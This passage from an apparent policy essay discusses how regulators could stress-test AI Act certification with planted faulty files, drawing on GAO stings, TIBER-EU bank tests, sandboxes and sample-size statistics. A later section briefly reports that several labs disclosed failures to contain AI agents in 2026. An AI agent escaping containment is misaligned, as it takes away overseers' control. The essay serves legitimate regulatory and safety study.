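The firms' advantage in speed has the most evidence. Regulators took years to respond to the redesigned cars and vans. SocioHack's simulated regulator issued a patch after every round, but the model still found new loopholes. The regulators' advantages are less certain because most depend on changes that governments haven't made, such as new tribunals or early access to models.

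Researchers can help by telling regulators about loopholes first. Blair-Stanek and colleagues gave all 36 of their tax strategies to researchers at the US tax authority and published only five. That gives the authority a head start, though Congress may still have to change the law if a strategy turns out to be legal.

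## How to stress-test a compliance regime

GAO's investigators mostly tested whether officials would believe a lie, while Yew and colleagues looked for ways an honest firm could get around a statute. To learn why an unsafe AI system got through, a regulator needs a test that can distinguish deceived officials from gaps in the law. The decisions the regulator makes before submitting anything mostly determine whether the test can do this.

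### The step and the submission

The tester first has to choose which step of the compliance process to test. Most Annex III systems go through internal control, which has no outside assessor to deceive, but a regulator can test the steps around it. It could register an imaginary CV program as exempt under Article 6(3) and see whether any authority asks for the provider's reasons. It could also report a fault it already knows about in a real product and time the response. Notified bodies, which are outside assessors, are easier to test directly, but only for biometrics and for regulated products that need one. Any test would only be practice until the high-risk duties start to apply in December 2027.

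A paper file is the cheapest submission. It shows how carefully an assessor reads but not whether the assessor would have run the system. A dummy product like the mandarin net fails as soon as someone insists on a working sample. A working system costs the most and is the only way to test an assessor who takes measurements. For the emergency-call software, the testers would need the trained model, thousands of past calls and the matching hospital diagnoses, all on a computer with no link to a real emergency line.

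One route through a regime may be much weaker than another. *Investigative Operations* (Kutz, 2007) describes investigators who posed as hurricane victims and applied for federal aid. The agency's website checked their data and rejected them, but they registered by telephone and received cheques. A test that used only the website would have made the controls look sound.

### Telling a lawful gap from a missed breach

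Before submitting anything, the testers should write down which requirement the system breaks, if any, and give the note to someone outside the team, so that nobody can reinterpret the result later. What an approval means then depends on what they submitted:

| Submission | What an approval would mean |
|---|---|
| A fault that breaks a named requirement, disclosed in the file | Missed breach: the assessor overlooked or misjudged the evidence |
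| The same fault, concealed | Missed breach: the assessor relied on the provider's word |
| A hazard that breaks no requirement | Lawful gap: the assessor applied the rules correctly |
| A system presented as exempt from the high-risk rules | Out of scope if the exemption really applies, otherwise a missed breach |

The emergency-call software could serve for the first three. One version of the file would report the 55% accuracy on atypical heart attacks and admit that the provider did nothing about it, while the other would leave the analysis out. Submitting both to comparable assessors would show whether they overlook problems the file discloses or fail to check for ones it omits. These failures need different remedies.

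The third version needs a different fault, because a competent provider should have foreseen atypical heart attacks. The testers could make the software give low priority to callers who use one brand of phone. The invented provider's file would then truthfully describe a thorough search that missed this hazard.

Someone also has to confirm that the third version complies. Several lawyers could read the file independently while emergency doctors judge whether the software is dangerous. If the lawyers agree that it complies and the doctors agree that it is dangerous, the regulator has found a gap in the rules without deceiving anyone. The lawyers may well disagree, as the legal experts in AIReg-Bench did. That would suggest the requirement is too vague for assessors to apply consistently.

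### Who knows, and what counts as a pass

Kutz distinguishes "red team" operations, in which GAO gives an agency no warning, from "blue team" operations, in which the agency is warned. GAO uses red teams for undercover work and blue teams to test agencies' computer systems. Warnings can ruin a test, and Congress asked about GAO's procedures in 2007 partly because of concerns that senior managers at the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) had tipped off airport screeners. GAO's investigators guard against leaks by using only public information and never consulting insiders.

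Keeping the test completely secret also carries a risk, because a notified body that spots a forged file may call the police or warn other notified bodies. GAO guards against this with a backup team that identifies itself if someone uncovers the operation. Testers can also tell one or two senior people at the organisation in advance.

Testers also need to prepare for questions. When GAO's investigators applied to buy surplus military equipment under a false name, a Defense Department official called to ask why the applicant had no credit history. The investigator persuaded the official with the help of a fake utility bill, and the department approved the application. Such an approval depends partly on the investigator's skill, so investigators who submit similar files should agree beforehand on what they will say and what evidence they will produce.

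The testers should count a system as having passed only if it receives a certificate. The *BMJ* and *Radar* both stopped before that point, so the certifiers could argue that they would have refused in the end. A rejection doesn't necessarily show that the assessor found the safety fault, since a notified body might reject the emergency-call file over a missing signature and approve it a week later. The testers should correct such errors and resubmit, and count the safety fault as caught only if the assessor names it or demands evidence that would expose it.

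Some of the files should contain no fault, to expose an assessor who rejects every file from an unknown company. If a notified body approves 95% of sound files and 75% of faulty ones, the regulator would need about 50 files of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level.

### How many submissions it takes

Energy Star certified 15 of GAO's 20 products, or 75%. If those were a random sample of faulty applications, the 95% confidence interval for the true pass rate would be about 51% to 91%. Without the three products on which officials hadn't decided, the rate is 15 of 17, or 88%, with an interval of about 64% to 99%. Either way, GAO had enough evidence that the programme was weak, but too small a sample to estimate the pass rate precisely.

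Showing that an assessor is good takes more work. To show with the customary 95% confidence that a notified body passes fewer than 5% of faulty files, a regulator needs to see it reject 59 in a row. If the true rate were 5%, the chance of 58 straight rejections would be 0.95⁵⁸, or 5.1%, and the chance of 59 would be 4.8%. If the notified body approves one faulty file, the regulator needs to test 93 in total.

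A regulator can detect a very careless assessor much sooner. An assessor that passes 75% of faulty files would reject three in a row only 1.6% of the time. The regulator can therefore start by sending each notified body a few faulty files, then concentrate on the bodies that approve at least one.

The average pass rate across notified bodies can look tolerable even when one body is very lenient. If 19 of 20 bodies each passed 2% of faulty files and the other passed 80%, the average would be 5.9% when all received the same number of faulty files. But a manufacturer that had found the lenient body would have an 80% chance of getting a faulty file passed.

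Nor does the pass rate for faulty files say how likely a certified product is to be dangerous, because that also depends on how many dangerous products apply. Take 10,000 applicants, of whom 2% are hazardous, and suppose that 95% of the safe ones pass:

| | 75% of hazardous systems pass | 10% of hazardous systems pass |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous systems certified | 150 of 200 | 20 of 200 |
| Safe systems certified | 9,310 of 9,800 | 9,310 of 9,800 |
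| Chance that a certified system is hazardous | 1.6% | 0.2% |

A certificate from the lenient assessor lowers the chance of hazard only from 2% to 1.6%, so a buyer learns almost nothing from it. A certificate from the stricter assessor lowers it to about 0.2%. Yet a buyer who looked only at the share of certified products that turned out safe would see 98.4% and 99.8%, and might think both assessors were doing well.

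If 20% of applicants were hazardous, the corresponding figures would be about 16% and 2.6%. A regulator can't tell from planted files which of these markets it is dealing with, so it would also have to buy a random sample of certified systems and test them.

### Existing programmes as models

Three existing programmes contain parts of such a test:

| | GAO's covert tests | TIBER-EU attacks on banks | AI Act sandboxes |
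|---|---|---|---|
| Legal authority | General powers to investigate public money and evaluate programmes | Articles 26 and 27 of the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act | Article 57 of the AI Act |
| Who knows | Nobody at the tested agency | A small team at the bank | Everyone involved |
| Main safeguard | Senior approval of a written plan | Risk assessment and power to pause | Plan agreed with the regulator |
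| Follow-up | Briefing for the agency, then usually a public report | Remediation plan that supervisors assess | Exit report for the provider |

GAO traces its powers to a 1921 law that lets it investigate "the receipt, disbursement, and use of public money" and a 1970 law that lets it evaluate government programmes. Before an operation, according to Kutz, managers consider whether it could injure anyone and whether an agency's own inspector general should do it instead. By 2014, according to the GAO Office of Inspector General's *Financial Management*, an oversight board that included GAO's top lawyer had to approve every investigative plan. Investigators forge documents only with equipment that anyone can buy, which shows that an ordinary criminal could do the same. If they discover an immediate threat to public safety, they stop and alert law enforcement. After the operation, they hold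 a "corrective action briefing", where they tell the agency about the test and suggest remedies.

Briefing officials on a weakness doesn't guarantee that they will fix it. The TSA runs its own undercover tests, and GAO's *Transportation Security* (2008) concluded that the agency could do more to fix the weaknesses those tests found.

TIBER-EU is a framework for authorised cyberattacks on banks and other financial firms. The European Central Bank (ECB) first published it in 2018. Since January 2025, the Digital Operational Resilience Act has required selected firms to run such tests, normally at least every three years. The ECB's *TIBER-EU SSM Implementation Guide* (2025) explains how the tests work for the large banks that the ECB supervises.

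The bank sets up a small control team that knows about the test, and the bank's management approves the scope. One outside company studies who might want to attack the bank and how. Another then carries out realistic attacks on the bank's live systems. The staff who defend those systems, the blue team, believe that any attack they notice is real. Contracts forbid the attackers from bribing or threatening employees or endangering critical services. The control team can pause the test if a test manager from the supervising authority agrees. If the test does not stay secret, the ECB may refuse to recognise it.

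Afterwards the attackers and defenders each write a report and replay the attack together. The bank then draws up a plan to fix the weaknesses, and its supervisors assess the plan. The authority issues an attestation that confirms only that the bank ran the test properly. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025) says that a test doesn't end in a "pass or fail", because its purpose is to help the bank learn.

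A similar arrangement could work for notified bodies. The national authority that designates them could require each one to accept secret tests. The director would know that tests happen, but the assessors would not know which files were false. This would avoid much of the legal trouble of deceiving a company that never agreed to it. But a notified body has less incentive to cooperate than a bank, which has good reason to want its defences tested because a real attacker could rob it. A notified body earns its fees from manufacturers, and a director who knew the date of a test might be tempted to warn the staff. It would be safer for the director to consent in general and learn of each test only afterwards.

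The AI Act's sandboxes are more cooperative. A sandbox lets a provider develop and test a system under supervision for a limited time before selling it, following a plan agreed with the authority. The 2024 text gave member states until 2 August 2026 to set them up. *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (Ahern, 2025) traces the idea to British financial regulation, where the first sandbox opened in 2016.

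Providers join sandboxes voluntarily, so a company with something to hide can stay away. Ahern also doubts that sandboxes will attract enough honest providers. Sandboxes don't relax the Act's rules for participants, they raise worries about confidentiality, and completing one doesn't give a provider the presumption of conformity that comes with following a harmonised standard. She also warns of "sandbox arbitrage", in which companies choose the country whose authority interprets the Act most favourably.

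Sandboxes are a poor way to test whether an assessor would notice a concealed fault, but they are useful for finding gaps in the rules. An authority could bring in the software with the phone-brand fault, disclose the fault to everyone involved, and ask the provider's lawyers, a notified body and its own staff which requirement, if any, it breaks. If the same exercise in two countries gave different answers, the Commission would know which article needed guidance. The Act lets authorities suspend a sandbox test when they can't reduce a significant risk. It also protects providers from fines if they follow the sandbox plan and the authority's guidance in good faith, though they remain liable for damage to others.

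### Proposals for testing AI rules

Neil Chilson, a lawyer and former technologist at the US Federal Trade Commission, argued for testing AI laws before they pass. His *Red Teaming AI Legislation* (2024) applied the idea to SB 1047, a Californian bill that would have required developers of the largest models to write safety protocols and take "reasonable care" against catastrophic harm. Yew and colleagues cite his work as a forerunner of theirs, but he was mainly looking for a different flaw.

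One of Chilson's two scenarios takes place in 2030. A security company checks its software updates with a tool built on a large AI model. The tool misses an error, and a faulty update shuts down computers across California and causes $400 million of damage. The bill set a $500 million threshold for this kind of "critical harm", but it also covered other grave harms of "comparable severity". Chilson argues that an ambitious prosecutor would use that phrase to pursue the model's developer, even one that had followed every procedure, and would treat the accident itself as proof of insufficient care. In his other scenario, officials opposed to AI delay new models through investigations and guidance.

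Both concern a law that officials use too aggressively against a company that may have complied. Chilson also lists an auditor who follows the letter of the law while keeping a client happy. That example is much closer to the problem of unsafe systems that pass, but he doesn't work through it. He was a critic of the bill, and a supporter would probably have started with the auditor. A legislature that wanted a complete picture would need both critics and supporters as testers.

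Chilson says that amendments to SB 1047 had already dealt with several of the critics' concerns, for instance by removing criminal penalties. The governor vetoed the bill in September 2024 and signed a successor, SB 53, a year later. Frazier, Rozenshtein and Wiener (2025), in *Scaling Laws*, discuss what SB 53's sponsor learned from the first attempt. Chilson also announced a red-teaming programme for AI legislation in general.

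A government could offer a bounty to anyone who reports a loophole in a statute, as software companies do for security flaws. It would have to decide what counts as a loophole, since a company may regard the same reading as the plain meaning of the law. The bounty would also have to compete with what a company would pay to keep the discovery private. Tax authorities have instead made disclosure compulsory. Since 2004, Britain has required promoters of certain tax-avoidance schemes to disclose them to the tax authority, usually within days of offering them to clients. An equivalent for AI would require law firms to report designs whose main purpose is to escape the high-risk rules.

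Checks similar to planted-fault checks of notified bodies also exist in other fields. American medical laboratories must regularly analyse samples whose contents the organiser knows, and a laboratory that fails repeatedly can lose the right to perform that test. The staff usually know which samples are being used to check them, so the results show what a laboratory can do rather than what it does on an ordinary day. A notified body could receive emergency-call files on the same terms. Secret files would be more informative, but even an open exercise would reveal a body with nobody able to spot the heart-attack problem.

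Researchers have already tried AI search on existing rules, in SocioHack and in the tax prototype that Fratrič and colleagues built for policymakers. A ministry could run such a search on a bill before publishing it. It would still need lawyers to sort the results, because the models accepted many broken tax strategies as sound. It should also repeat the search when stronger models appear, since a model from 2028 might find loopholes that the 2026 models missed.

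### Fraud and harm to the people tested

Coast IRB, the ethics board that approved GAO's sham trial, called the operation illegal. Its press release, *Coast IRB Tells Congressional Committee Sting Operation Was Illegal and Harmful* (Applied Clinical Trials, 2009), accuses GAO of mail and wire fraud and of forging a medical licence in violation of Virginia law. Coast's chief executive, Daniel Dueber, told Congress that the company had spent over $100,000 defending itself and laid off at least five people. He thought a conference of industry leaders could have identified the problems without hurting anyone.

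The complaint is partly fair. Coast had committed no crime, and its employees were harmed by a test they hadn't agreed to. But a conference would hardly have revealed that Coast would approve a plan that two other boards refused. Coast says it discovered the deception about four months after the approval, when Congress asked for documents. It then changed its procedures to verify more of what applicants say, which is what a test like this should achieve.

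Entrapment is a weaker objection. In American law, it is a defence for people induced by officials to commit a crime they weren't otherwise inclined to commit. Nobody prosecuted Coast, and GAO asked it only to do its usual work. A regulator could reduce the harm by publishing an assessor's name only after a second failure.

Anyone without GAO's powers, such as a university team, could face prosecution for sending a notified body a false medical licence. Under the ECB's framework, authorities should check national law before adopting it, and firms should get a legal analysis of activities such as collecting employees' passwords or sending people in under false identities. EU market surveillance authorities can already buy products under a cover identity, but that power is for inspecting real goods and doesn't clearly extend to inventing a manufacturer. A short clause in the rules on designating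 notified bodies would settle the question.

### Cost, leaks and escapes

GAO's undercover work is cheap by government standards. Its Office of Inspector General reports that the unit received just over $50,000 for investigative activities in fiscal year 2012, which doesn't appear to include salaries. Even small sums need supervision, though. The inspector general found no fraud or waste, but investigators had kept about $7,000 of expired funds.

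Certifiers' fees would be a larger expense. Fees for 59 submissions would total between about €160,000 and €3 million at the prices that notified bodies quoted the *BMJ* for the hip, not including the cost of building a working system. False files would also use up assessors' time while real manufacturers wait. The ECB gives cost as a reason for testing banks only every three years or so, and a regulator could limit its own costs by starting with the notified bodies that handle the most dangerous products.

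Publishing the results could show people how to evade the rules. GAO usually keeps its invented names secret, never releases recordings that a criminal could use as a "road map", and lets the agency check a draft for sensitive details when national security is involved. Software researchers often tell the manufacturer first and publish once the flaw is fixed, but a loophole in a statute might take years to close. Keeping the loophole secret for that long would protect the public only if companies' lawyers didn't find it, and would remove much of the pressure on legislators to close it. A reasonable compromise is to publish immediately how many faulty files passed and which requirement failed, but withhold the exact method.

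A hazardous system could also escape from the test. LawAI, a legal research institute, notes that within a few weeks in 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Britain's AI Security Institute all disclosed serious failures to contain AI agents. This is a good reason not to use a powerful agent as the test product. The emergency-call software can't hurt anyone without live calls, and a weak model with a planted fault would be enough for most tests. To test how an assessor judges the risks of the strongest models, a regulator could submit a file without a model.

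Certifiers may learn to recognise the tests, as engine software can recognise an emissions test. Invented companies can give a test away because they have no customers, no employees with a work history and no earlier products. A regulator could instead borrow genuine files from manufacturers, change one result in each, and submit them through the usual channels. If assessors can't tell the altered files from the rest, their suspicion is useful because they have to treat every file as a possible test.

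### Liability instead of testing

Some critics would rather make companies pay for the harm they cause than improve the checks before sale. Chilson argues that ordinary tort and consumer-protection law may already be enough for powerful models. In an article reposted by Encode, an AI policy group, he says that requiring government approval in advance "would create a false sense of security". The figures for the lenient assessor partly support him, because buyers would trust a certificate that barely changed the odds.

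Liability has an advantage over testing because it can cover hazards that no rule-maker foresaw. In the earlier example of a test that measured only ordinary ranking mistakes, the company put 7 of its 10 units of effort into avoiding those mistakes and 3 into handling atypical heart attacks. If the courts doubled what each point of harm cost the company, it would shift to a 6–4 split, and total harm would fall from 58 points to 52 without anyone adding heart attacks to the test.

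But the company responds only to damages it expects to pay. If only one victim in ten could prove that the software caused the harm, the expected cost would fall to a tenth, and the company would put all 10 units into the measured hazard, raising total harm to 100. A company can also go bankrupt, as PIP did, and no developer could pay for a large enough catastrophe.

The EU has made such claims somewhat easier. Its 2024 Product Liability Directive covers software, including AI, and applies to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, they can also presume a defect or its link to the harm if the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. Meeting safety requirements counts in a company's favour but doesn't settle whether its product was defective, so someone harmed by a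 compliant but unsafe system could still win.

Such a victim would still need a reason to suspect the software. A regulator could supply one by running the software on past calls and publishing its accuracy for each diagnosis. The company would then find it hard to argue afterwards that nobody could have known.
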